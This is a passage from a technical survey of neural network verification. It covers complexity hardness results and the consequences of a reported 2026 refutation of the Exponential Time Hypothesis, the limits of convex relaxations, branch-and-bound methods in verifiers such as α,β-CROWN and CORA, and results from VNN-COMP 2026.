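Verifying deeper networks is at least as hard. W[1] is the first in a sequence of classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on, each containing the one before. Froese and colleagues prove that verifying networks with ℓ layers is W[ℓ-1]-hard in the number of inputs. If the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even for a single input. One input can be enough because a deep network can fold its range repeatedly. For example, the function 2·max(0, x) - 4·max(0, x - 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it 20 times in a row uses only 40 ReLUs but creates about a million linear regions.

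Some questions about networks with few inputs are tractable. Earlier work by Froese and others showed that, for one hidden layer, deciding whether two different inputs give the same output is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, d. Froese and colleagues now prove that this no longer holds with a second hidden layer.

### Random noise in the weights

Hard instances might depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which real networks would rarely have. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, is similar. It can take exponential time on specially constructed problems, but Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that adding a little random noise to the numbers makes it fast on average. In this approach, called smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the problem and only the noise is random.

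Soltanalian shows that noise of a fixed size does not make exact verification easy in the same way. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^-11, or about 0.0005, is added to every weight and bias, whose original values lie between -1 and 1. If a sound and complete verifier took polynomial time on average over the noise, whichever network an adversary chose, then every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time randomised algorithm with a small chance of error. NP would then be contained in BPP, which most researchers also consider very unlikely.

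The proof again uses formulas that are either satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false. A threshold halfway between m/3 and 0.3·m leaves a gap of m/60, or about 0.017·m, on each side. Soltanalian bounds how far each noisy parameter can move the output. The sum of these bounds averages about 0.009·m, roughly half the gap, and the probability that noise changes the verdict is at most e^(-m/8). To solve the original problem, a program adds noise to the network, runs the verifier and stops it if it takes more than 100 times its average running time. This gives the correct answer with high probability.

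An ordinary NP-hardness proof would not be enough, because it may depend on detecting a single false clause among thousands. Soltanalian illustrated this with up to 128 copies of the eight-clause network described above. When every copy had a false clause, the bounds guaranteed the verdict in half the trials at a noise level of about 0.0011, whether there was one copy or 128. When only one clause in all 128 copies was false, that level fell to 0.0000085.

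The theorem does not cover larger noise, which could make the problem easier. It also does not rule out fast exact analysis for networks with few unstable neurons, special architectures or large margins produced by training.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, but it doesn't determine how much time a problem needs. Froese and colleagues argued that, with a fixed number of layers, any algorithm needs time that grows like N^(c·d) for some constant c > 0, which makes enumerating linear regions essentially optimal. Their result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis states that there is a constant δ > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case.

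The hypothesis is false. On October 26, 2026, less than two months after the latest revision of the paper by Froese and colleagues, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time

2^O(n·log log n/√(log n))

The exponent still grows almost as fast as n, but its ratio to n shrinks toward zero, so no constant c works. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm that an internal Claude model found on October 16 without human input. Both refutations have computer-checked proofs.

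The running-time bound for verification has therefore lost its support. ETH implied that finding a clique of size k takes time n^(c·k), and the reduction by Froese and colleagues carried this over to networks with about k inputs. The reduction is still correct, but the clique bound relied on a false assumption. The verification bound itself may still be true. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, makes this point about all the results that relied on ETH.

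The proofs of NP-hardness and W-hardness do not use ETH, so they remain valid. Their practical meaning depends on two other assumptions: that P differs from NP, and that problems hard for W[1] are not fixed-parameter tractable. The second used to follow from ETH but now has to be assumed separately. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) uses this second assumption to recover many older bounds for graph problems. For verification, the assumption still rules out a running time of f(d)·N^c, but not one such as N^√d, which for nine inputs (d = 9) would reduce the exponent from 9 to 3.

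Other assumptions give sharper bounds. One, proposed by Stefan Szeider and described by Molter, concerns graphs whose points form a k × k grid. It states that finding a clique with one point from each row takes essentially as long as trying all k^k choices. This would restore the old bound for cliques and, through the reduction by Froese and colleagues, the N^(c·d) bound for verification. But the proposal is new and has been tested less than ETH, which withstood 27 years of attempts to refute it before it failed.

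Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. Its equivalent form for 3-SAT rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99), where n is raised to a power below 1. The new algorithms do not contradict the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues prove that such a bound carries over to any problem that can encode 3-SAT formulas without a large increase in size. Soltanalian's networks meet this condition because they grow in proportion to the formula. So if the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, no complete verifier can handle every network of size N in time 2^(N^0.99), even with only one hidden layer.

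The new 3-SAT algorithms also do not provide a fast verifier. The reductions in this section turn formulas into networks, but verifying a network with a 3-SAT algorithm requires turning the network into a formula. This is possible because reachability is in NP, but it can greatly increase the number of variables. Computational Complexity gives this increase as the reason the algorithm brings nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman. It adds that a subexponential algorithm for all of NP would require a far faster one for 3-SAT.

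A rough calculation for an ACAS Xu network shows the size of the increase. The network has about 13,000 weights, and multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes roughly a thousand logic gates. With one variable per gate, the formula has about 13 million variables. Even if the constant hidden in the O(·) were only 1, the exponent in the new running time would be over 12 million, compared with 300 for trying every sign pattern of the network's 300 ReLUs.

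The algorithm is not useful for solving formulas in practice either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Practical 3-SAT solvers instead use conflict-driven clause learning, which derives a new clause from each failed partial assignment to avoid repeating the mistake. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the new algorithm will beat conflict-driven clause learning.

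## What convex relaxations cannot prove

Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee tight bounds on every network. Several families of convex relaxation could not guarantee them even with unlimited time, because on some networks the best bound possible within the family is looser than the true range. A verifier that relies on such a relaxation alone therefore returns "unknown" for some robust networks.

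### The limit for separate neurons

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) derives the best bound available to any method that encloses each activation function separately, a limit it calls the convex relaxation barrier. For ReLU networks, reaching this bound means using the triangle relaxation at every neuron and solving linear programs for every neuron's range and for the margin, which is essentially the approximate star-set method. Intervals, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly use looser enclosures or avoid solving the linear programs exactly, so their bounds cannot be better.

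The barrier also applies to verifiers that use the Lagrangian dual. They keep the ReLU exact but drop the equations that link the layers and add a penalty for violating them, which still gives a valid bound. Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound of this kind equals the one from the triangle relaxation.

They then measured how much the barrier matters in practice, using more than 22 CPU-years on a 1,000-node cluster. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact method is a mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit, and the fast relaxation chooses its linear bounds by a fixed rule. An image counts as "not robust" if the network misclassifies it or the solver finds a counterexample.

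| Training | ε | Not robust | Unproved, exact method | Unproved, best triangle bound | Unproved, fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.2% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On the relaxation's own bounds | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| On the relaxation's own bounds | 0.3 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

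For the network trained on adversarial examples, at least 27% of the test images are robust but cannot be proved robust using a separate triangle relaxation for each ReLU. The share could be as high as 45%, because the exact solver ran out of time on some images. This share is close to zero for networks trained to have good relaxation bounds, although the one trained at ε = 0.3 misclassifies 39% of unmodified images.

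Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest provable ε on ten MNIST images. For networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, that value was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded. This gap is weaker evidence for the barrier, because the attack may have missed closer counterexamples.

### When no equivalent network helps

A loose bound may be due to the particular network rather than the function it computes. The network max(0, x) - max(0, x) always outputs zero, but for x between -1 and 1, separate triangle relaxations of the two neurons give the range [-0.5, 0.5] because they allow the neurons to take different values for the same x. A network with a constant output of zero computes the same function and has exact bounds. A much stronger result would show that every network computing a given function has loose bounds.

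Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved a result of this kind for interval analysis in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. Suppose a classifier with one input must give a negative output at -2, a positive one at 0 and a negative one at 2. Because the points are 2 apart, the classifier could be robust around each of them for every radius below 1. If it is, its output must be zero at -1 and 1, where the sign changes. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs, the range that interval analysis computes for some interval strictly between them includes that output. Here, that range includes zero even though the true output is positive throughout the interval. Interval analysis therefore cannot prove any ReLU network robust at all of these radii.

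The function 1 - |x| classifies the three points robustly at every radius below 1. A network can compute it as 1 - max(0, x) - max(0, -x). On [-r, r] the true minimum is 1 - r, but interval analysis bounds the two max terms separately and gives a lower bound of 1 - 2r. It therefore cannot prove that the output stays positive on this interval once r reaches 0.5.

The three-point theorem is too weak to explain the low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, although Mirman and colleagues offer their results as an explanation. Certified accuracy was then about 60%, compared with ordinary accuracy above 95%. A 2020 theorem shows that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates the function as closely as desired, with interval bounds as close as desired to the function's true range. Some network can therefore be proved robust on the three points at a radius of 0.99.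 The three-point theorem only rules out proving a single network robust at every radius below 1.

One theorem covers networks with one hidden layer that must output exactly 1 or -1 at points spaced 2 apart with alternating classes. With at least 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust at radius α. For α = 0.5, nine points are enough. Networks with one hidden layer can classify these points robustly, so the limitation is in the interval analysis.

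*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) asks the same question about tighter relaxations. It calls an analysis precise if it gives the exact output range on every input box. The table shows, for piecewise linear functions of one input, whether there is always a network that computes the function and has a precise analysis.

| Relaxation | Functions that only rise or only fall | Convex functions | All functions |
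|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly or triangle | yes | yes | unknown |
| Several neurons enclosed together | yes | yes | yes |

Baader and colleagues prove that, with two inputs, triangle relaxations applied to each ReLU separately are imprecise even for the function max(x1, x2), whichever finite ReLU network computes it. Yet the function's exact range on a box is easy to find. Because the function never decreases when an input increases, evaluating it at the box's lowest and highest corners gives the range.

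The condition "on every box" is essential to this result. On the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the network y = x2 + max(0, x1 - x2) computes the larger input, and the triangle relaxation bounds y by 1.5. Adding a layer that computes 1 - max(0, 1 - y) does not change the output on this square, because y never exceeds 1 there. But the new output cannot exceed 1 even in the relaxation, so the bound becomes exact. On the smaller square from 0 to 0.5, the extra layer does not tighten the bound, which is 0.75 although the true maximum is 0.5. Choosing the layer also requires knowing the exact maximum in advance, so it does not help find a bound.

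### Enclosing neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation uses inequalities that involve several neurons at once. In the example network, the inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2 lowers the upper bound on y from 3, which the triangles give, to the exact maximum of 2. A verifier can derive this inequality because every reachable (z1, z2) lies in the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2 and max(0, z) is never larger than |z|.

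This works only if the verifier uses the diamond. If it used only the bounds of -2 and 2 on each of z1 and z2, it would have to allow z1 = z2 = 2, which gives h1 + h2 = 4. Salman and colleagues prove that when the inputs to a ReLU layer fill a box, the tightest convex enclosure of the whole layer is just the separate triangles combined. Enclosing neurons together therefore helps only when the verifier also accounts for how their inputs depend on each other.

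A tighter enclosure of each neuron on its own can also use this dependence. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, enclose the output of a neuron together with all the values that feed into it, instead of only their weighted sum. In the example network, this gives the inequalities

- h1 ≤ 1 + x2
- h2 ≤ 1 - x2

Both are valid because x1 is at most 1 and the right-hand sides are never negative. Adding them cancels x2 and again gives y ≤ 2. The same approach gives the exact bound for max(x1, x2) on the unit square.

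For a neuron with n inputs, the triangle's upper bound can be looser than the tighter enclosure's by an amount proportional to n. The tighter enclosure may need exponentially many inequalities, but a program does not have to list them all. Given a point outside the enclosure, it can find, in time proportional to n, an inequality that excludes the point, and add only that one. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also built a faster version that carries linear bounds back through the network, as DeepPoly does. In their experiments, this version certified more images than the best method that uses only a separate triangle for each neuron.

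Semidefinite programs can also represent interactions between neurons. Salman and colleagues note that these relaxations are sometimes tighter and sometimes looser than applying the triangle relaxation to each neuron separately. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) proves that one semidefinite relaxation, based on writing polynomials as sums of squares, is exact for a class of one-layer networks in which neurons share inputs only in pairs.

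### Why enclosing a whole layer is not enough

Convex relaxations that work layer by layer remain incomplete even when they enclose all the neurons of a layer together. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves this for the strongest such relaxation. For each layer, it computes the convex hull of all possible combinations of the layer's inputs and outputs, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them, regardless of how much computation this takes.

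One of their constructions is small enough to check by hand. The input x lies between -1 and 1, and the network computes:

- u1 = max(0, x + 1) and u2 = max(0, x)
- y = |u1 - 1| + |u2 - 0.5|

Each absolute value consists of two further ReLUs.

| Input x | (u1, u2) | y |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | (0, 0) | 1.5 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.5 |
| none | (1, 0.5) | 0 |

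The true minimum of y is 0.5. If y is the correct class's score and the only rival scores a constant 0.25, the network is robust with a margin of 0.25. The relaxation cannot prove this, for the following reasons:

1. The reachable values of (u1, u2) form a bent path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and on to (2, 1).
2. Any convex set that contains both ends of the path also contains their midpoint, (1, 0.5), which no input can produce.
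3. The constraints on the next layer involve only that layer's own inputs and outputs, and they must allow every point in the convex set it receives. They therefore cannot rule out (1, 0.5).
4. At (1, 0.5), y would be 0, so the computed lower bound is at most 0 and the verdict is "unknown".

The same argument applies whenever a hidden layer's reachable set is not convex and the later layers reach their minimum or maximum over its convex hull at a point outside the set.

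Mao and colleagues also prove that the error can be arbitrarily large. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 raises it from 0.5 to 500, but this alone means little because the margin grows by the same factor if the rival's score is scaled too. Their result on relative error is more informative. For any factor, there is a network whose computed output range is at least that many times as wide as the true range. Its later layers output values near zero on the reachable set but large values at unreachable points in the set's convex hull.

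A relaxation could enclose several consecutive layers together. In the small network above, one that covered all the layers would rule out (1, 0.5). To defeat relaxations that cover only part of the network, Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass u1 and u2 on unchanged. With enough of these layers, no group enclosed together includes both the bend and the absolute values, so the error returns. They prove that a relaxation covering any fixed fraction of the layers, even 99%, fails on some network. Covering all the layers gives exact bounds, but computing that enclosure is no easier than the original verification problem.

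The results also hold for sigmoid and tanh networks, and the proofs are computer-checked in Lean. The results show that no fixed relaxation of this kind is exact on every network, but not how large the error is on trained networks. The padded networks are also artificial, since a verifier could first remove the layers that do nothing.

### What restores exact bounds

Splitting the perturbation set can remove the error. Cutting the small network's input range at x = 0 turns the bent path into two straight segments. Each segment is convex, so the relaxation adds no unreachable values of (u1, u2) and finds the true minimum of 0.5 on both halves. In general, the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on a piece of the perturbation set if the piece's values form a convex set at the input to each ReLU layer. Branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one, can therefore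 prove bounds that the relaxation alone cannot.

A stronger relaxation may need far fewer pieces. Mao and colleagues consider a network that finds the largest of d numbers between 0 and 1 by comparing them one at a time. Their multi-neuron relaxation gives the exact range without splitting, while a search that uses DeepPoly and splits on unstable neurons needs 2^(d-1) pieces, or 512 for ten numbers. This is a favourable example, and they leave a practical algorithm to future work. Finding suitable pieces and checking that their images are convex may require a lot of computation.

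Mao and colleagues also prove that, for any network and perturbation set, an equivalent network exists on which the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. They build it by adding layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum. The same clipping makes interval bounds exact on a single perturbation set, so the result does not show an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, although they present it as one. The impossibility result they cite for max(x1, x2) requires exact bounds on every box, while theirs concerns one chosen set. Multi-neuron relaxations do have an advantage in that they can give exact bounds on networks without these added layers, such as the original network for max(x1, x2).

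### Joint bounds for a few neurons

Computing joint inequalities for every neuron is expensive, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three neurons at a time. Their method works in four steps:

1. DeepPoly computes initial bounds for the whole network.
2. A scoring rule, adapted from rules for choosing where to split, selects one layer and the two or three neurons in it whose separate bounds seem to loosen the output most.
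3. The program derives inequalities that link these neurons. To tighten an inequality, it bounds each combination of the neurons' signs separately and keeps the weakest bound, which is valid for all of them.
4. Linear programs use the new inequalities to narrow the ranges of neurons throughout the network.

The program repeats these steps up to ten times. There are 4 inequalities for a group of two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, which is why Shmuel and Katz stop at three. Their worked example tries to prove that a network's output is never negative. DeepPoly gives a lower bound of -0.15, and joint inequalities for two neurons raise it to 0.1, which completes the proof.

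The method was added to Marabou, a verifier that combines bounds with splitting, and tested on 344 robustness queries for small MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. The three versions differed only in their initial bounds, because Marabou used DeepPoly after the first split.

| Initial bounds | Queries solved | Average time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly only | 202 | 751 s |
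| Joint inequalities for a few neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint inequalities for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

The average times cover different sets of queries, so the number solved is the better measure. The largest gain was on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the partial method solved 98 of 100 queries and DeepPoly solved 33. The version that used joint inequalities for nearly all neurons solved none of these queries, because the inequalities took too long to compute. But on a network with multiplication and softmax layers, it solved all 36 queries, compared with 29 for the partial method and 10 for DeepPoly. So more joint inequalities can help when there is enough time to compute them.

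On most of the networks, DeepPoly alone was faster for dozens of easier queries that did not need tighter bounds. The tests were also narrow, since 144 of the 344 queries concerned a single MNIST image. Shmuel and Katz themselves wrote the version for nearly all neurons as a stand-in for existing multi-neuron methods, so its long running times may not be typical of other tools.

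## Splitting the problem, and what current verifiers can prove

When an enclosure is too loose to settle a property, a verifier can split the problem into smaller cases and enclose each one separately. Most leading verifiers use this method, called branch and bound. For ReLU networks it can in principle always settle the property, but the number of cases can grow exponentially, so what a verifier can prove in practice depends on its time limit.

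### Branch and bound

A verifier usually runs an attack first, because finding a counterexample ends the search immediately. If the attack fails, the verifier starts a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole perturbation set, and repeats these steps:

1. **Bound.** It takes a case from the list and computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the network is robust on that case and the verifier drops it.
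2. **Test.** Otherwise, it runs the network on an input that looks likely to violate the property, such as the one where the bound is lowest. If the property fails there, the verdict is "violated".
3. **Choose.** It selects an unstable neuron or an input range to split.
4. **Split.** It replaces the case with two smaller ones and returns to step 1.

The verifier returns "proved" when the list is empty and "unknown" if time runs out first. Exact enumeration splits at every unstable neuron, whereas branch and bound splits only the cases that the bounds cannot settle.

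In the example network, A scores 2.5 and the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 3. Splitting on the first neuron gives two cases:

- If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y = h2, which is at most 2. This case needs no further split, although z2 can still have either sign.
- If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2. The upper line for h2 is still 0.5·(x1 - x2) + 1, so y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. This bound reaches 3 at (1, 1), so the case stays open.

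Splitting the open case on the second neuron settles it:

- If z2 ≤ 0, then y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
- If z2 ≥ 0, then y = 2·x1, which is also at most 2.

Two splits therefore produce three cases, and y ≤ 2 in each, which proves the property. Exact enumeration needed four pieces. The saving can be much larger in bigger networks, because dropping a case with k unstable neurons avoids enumerating up to 2^k pieces.

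The order of the splits also matters. Splitting on a neuron that barely affects the output produces two cases about as hard as the original. Verifiers therefore score neurons by how much their loose bounds seem to affect the result, using rules like those Shmuel and Katz adapted for their joint inequalities.

### Splitting on inputs or on neurons

A verifier can also halve the range of one input. In the example network, splitting the range of x1 at 0 and then the right half at 0.5 leaves three cases, and the triangle relaxation settles them all.

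| Range of x1 | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| -1 to 0 | 1.33 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 |

Both neurons are still unstable in every case, but their ranges are narrower, so the triangles fit more closely. But the bounds approach the true maximum only gradually. If A scored 2.05, the two neuron splits would still be enough, while halving x1 repeatedly would take six splits. If the task were to prove y ≤ 2, input splitting with these bounds would never finish, because any box that includes the corner (1, 1) has a bound slightly above 2. Neuron splitting always finishes, because once a case has no unstable neurons left, the network is affine on it and a linear program can settle it exactly.

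The choice between splitting inputs and splitting neurons depends mostly on the number of inputs. Halving each input's range once produces 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but 2^784 for an MNIST digit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes input splitting as suited to control tasks with few inputs. Input splitting works with any activation function. Splitting a neuron makes a ReLU exactly linear in each case, but for a smooth function such as tanh it only tightens the enclosure.

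### Optimised bounds in α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026 and several earlier competitions, combines branch and bound with the linear bounds of CROWN. DeepPoly chooses the slope α of each neuron's lower bound by a fixed rule, whereas α,β-CROWN adjusts it by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

In the example, the lower bound on y is -2 times the larger of the two αs. If both start at 0.5, the bound is -1. Gradient ascent reduces them to 0, which gives the exact minimum of 0. Every bound along the way is valid, so stopping early can leave the bound loose but never unsound. The upper bound on y does not depend on α here, so proving that A wins still requires splitting.

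The β in the name refers to the way the program handles the conditions that splits add. Take the case z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, where y = x1 + x2. The lowest value of x1 + x2 on the whole square is -2, but this case contains only inputs for which it is at least 0. A linear program could take the condition into account, but solving one for every case is slow. α,β-CROWN instead subtracts β·z1, where β is zero or positive. Since z1 ≥ 0 in this case, the subtraction can only lower the value, so

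y ≥ y - β·z1 = (1 - β)·(x1 + x2)

The minimum of the right-hand side over the whole square is -2 for β = 0, -1 for β = 0.5 and 0 for β = 1. Gradient ascent adjusts β along with the αs, and again every allowed value gives a valid bound. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of cases at once.

α,β-CROWN also reuses information from finished cases. Suppose it has shown that no violation occurs when neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off, where "on" means that the ReLU's input is positive. Let s1 and s2 equal 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. Any remaining violation must satisfy s1 ≤ s2, and the program can add this inequality to all the open cases. Such an inequality is known as a cutting plane, because it cuts away part of the relaxation without removing any violating input. NeuralSAT, another leading verifier, does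 something similar with conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind practical 3-SAT solvers.

Memory limits the size of network that α,β-CROWN can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 gigabytes, before the program stores any bounds. They tried two ways of spreading the work over two GPUs. Storing half of each weight matrix on each GPU, and assembling a full matrix only when needed, reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks and left the bounds unchanged. Dividing the calculations as well halved peak memory, but required interval bounds for some hidden neurons, which shifted an output bound by 792 on one six-layer network.

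Even with the first method, the main bottleneck remains: the α values for individual neurons take up more memory than the weights during branch and bound.

### Refining the input set in CORA

CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes and can often discard part of the perturbation set without splitting it. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes the method, which works because the input and output zonotopes share the same factors. An inequality that describes the bad outputs therefore also constrains the inputs.

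The example network shows how this works. Its output zonotope, as computed earlier, is

y = x1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4

Class B can win only if y ≥ 2.5, which requires x1 ≥ 0.5 even when e3 and e4 are both 1, their largest value. Any violation must therefore lie in the right-hand quarter of the square, and CORA can discard the rest. On the remaining inputs, z1 and z2 range from -0.5 to 2, and the new zonotope is

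y = 1.6·x1 + 0.4 + 0.2·e3 + 0.2·e4

This is at most 2.4, which proves the property without splitting. The refinement cannot discard a real counterexample, because the zonotope contains every output the network can produce. If refinement alone is not enough, CORA splits inputs and neurons, then refines each case.

### VNN-COMP 2026

The regular track of the 2026 verification competition had 3,373 instances, grouped into 24 benchmarks of related problems. Anyone could propose a benchmark, and it joined the regular track if at least half the participants voted for it. All the tools ran on cloud computers of equal cost, and each team chose a machine with or without a GPU. Each benchmark was worth up to 100 points, regardless of its size. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400, and Vibecheck came second with 2,279.

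The table shows how many instances each tool solved, according to Ladner and colleagues. The results for the individual benchmarks add up to the same totals.

| Tool | Solved | Proved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
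| CORA | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 799 | 759 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 204 | 355 |
| Agate | 254 | 254 | 0 |

Some of the "proved" verdicts are weaker than proofs. SobolBox bases its verdicts on sampled outputs, and NNV and n2v both include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who also work on nnenum, built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI coding agent that wrote most of it. Vibecheck combines mostly familiar techniques, including zonotopes, star sets, α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, and branch and bound on a GPU. It solved only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, which builds on research papers going back to 2018. Programming effort may therefore no longer be a major obstacle to building a competitive verifier from published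 methods.

CORA's total reflects both how well its method works and how many kinds of network it could handle. It solved 1,388 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, and 1,080 of that difference came from 11 of the 24 benchmarks, where CORA solved none. On the other 13, CORA solved 1,776 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 2,084.

SuperSimple, a baseline verifier built by Konstantin Kaulen, shows roughly how much can be done without splitting. It runs an attack, then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and returns "unknown" if these fail. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties. The gap in proofs varied greatly between benchmarks.

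| Benchmark | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 120 | 121 |
| Sheared handwritten digits | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 161 | 418 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 0 | 139 |
| Vision transformers | 0 | 123 |

The zeros largely result from how the benchmarks were built. For the last three, the α,β-CROWN team had removed instances that simple CROWN-style bounds could prove. Those three benchmarks account for 389 of the 1,438 additional properties that α,β-CROWN proved. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and lacked cutting planes, so splitting does not explain the whole difference. Splitting was almost unnecessary on the malware networks.

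### Why the solve rate is high

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances, but this does not mean that it could verify 94% of the networks in use. Almost a third of the instances come from safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these. Without them, its solve rate is 91% and CORA's falls from 53% to 38%.

Benchmark proposers choose properties that verifiers have a reasonable chance of settling quickly. The rules limit each benchmark's total time to six hours, although two benchmarks exceeded this in 2026. The average limit per instance was about 2 minutes 20 seconds, and for safeNLP it was 20 seconds. Many proposers also enter the competition. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. Teams could adjust their tools' settings for each benchmark.

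Several benchmarks use networks trained in ways that make proofs easier. The CIFAR-100 networks, for example, were trained using CROWN's bounds. Even so, α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60 instances in one benchmark of such networks, though most of those instances were chosen because they were slow to verify.

A network with many parameters is not necessarily hard to verify. One benchmark contains image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of its 21 instances. The number of unstable neurons can matter more. The ReluSplitter benchmark contains existing networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of its instances, while PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple solved 52.

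Small networks can also be hard to verify. No tool proved the property in any of 45 instances on traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them. These classifiers have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, fewer than the CIFAR-100 networks.

The competition does show progress on fixed problems. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Four tools also solved all 100 instances of a benchmark of networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Solving these instances does not contradict the hardness results, which concern the worst case.

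### Vision transformers and VGG-16

Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image models, are harder to enclose than ordinary ReLU networks. Their self-attention layers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input. If p and q each range from -1 to 1, two valid linear lower bounds on their product are p + q - 1 and -p - q - 1. At p = q = 0, both bounds give -1, although the product is 0. Each attention layer contains many such products, followed by a softmax. To address this, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose a pair of linear enclosures with adjustable parameters for these products in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*.

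The two networks in the competition's vision-transformer benchmark are tiny, with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. One has two layers and the other three, each with three attention heads. They classify CIFAR-10 photographs with about 60% and 62% accuracy. Their designers made them shallow and narrow, replaced a standard type of layer with one that is easier to verify, and trained them on adversarial examples. The properties to be verified allow every colour value to change by at most ε = 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

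With 100 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. The designers had removed images with known counterexamples and images that were easy to verify, so these counts are not certified accuracies.

ACT reported proofs for all 200, which would be a major advance, but there are reasons for caution. It proved only 35 properties on the CIFAR-100 networks, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. Since the designers had removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, a wrong "proved" verdict on the rest would be hard to detect.

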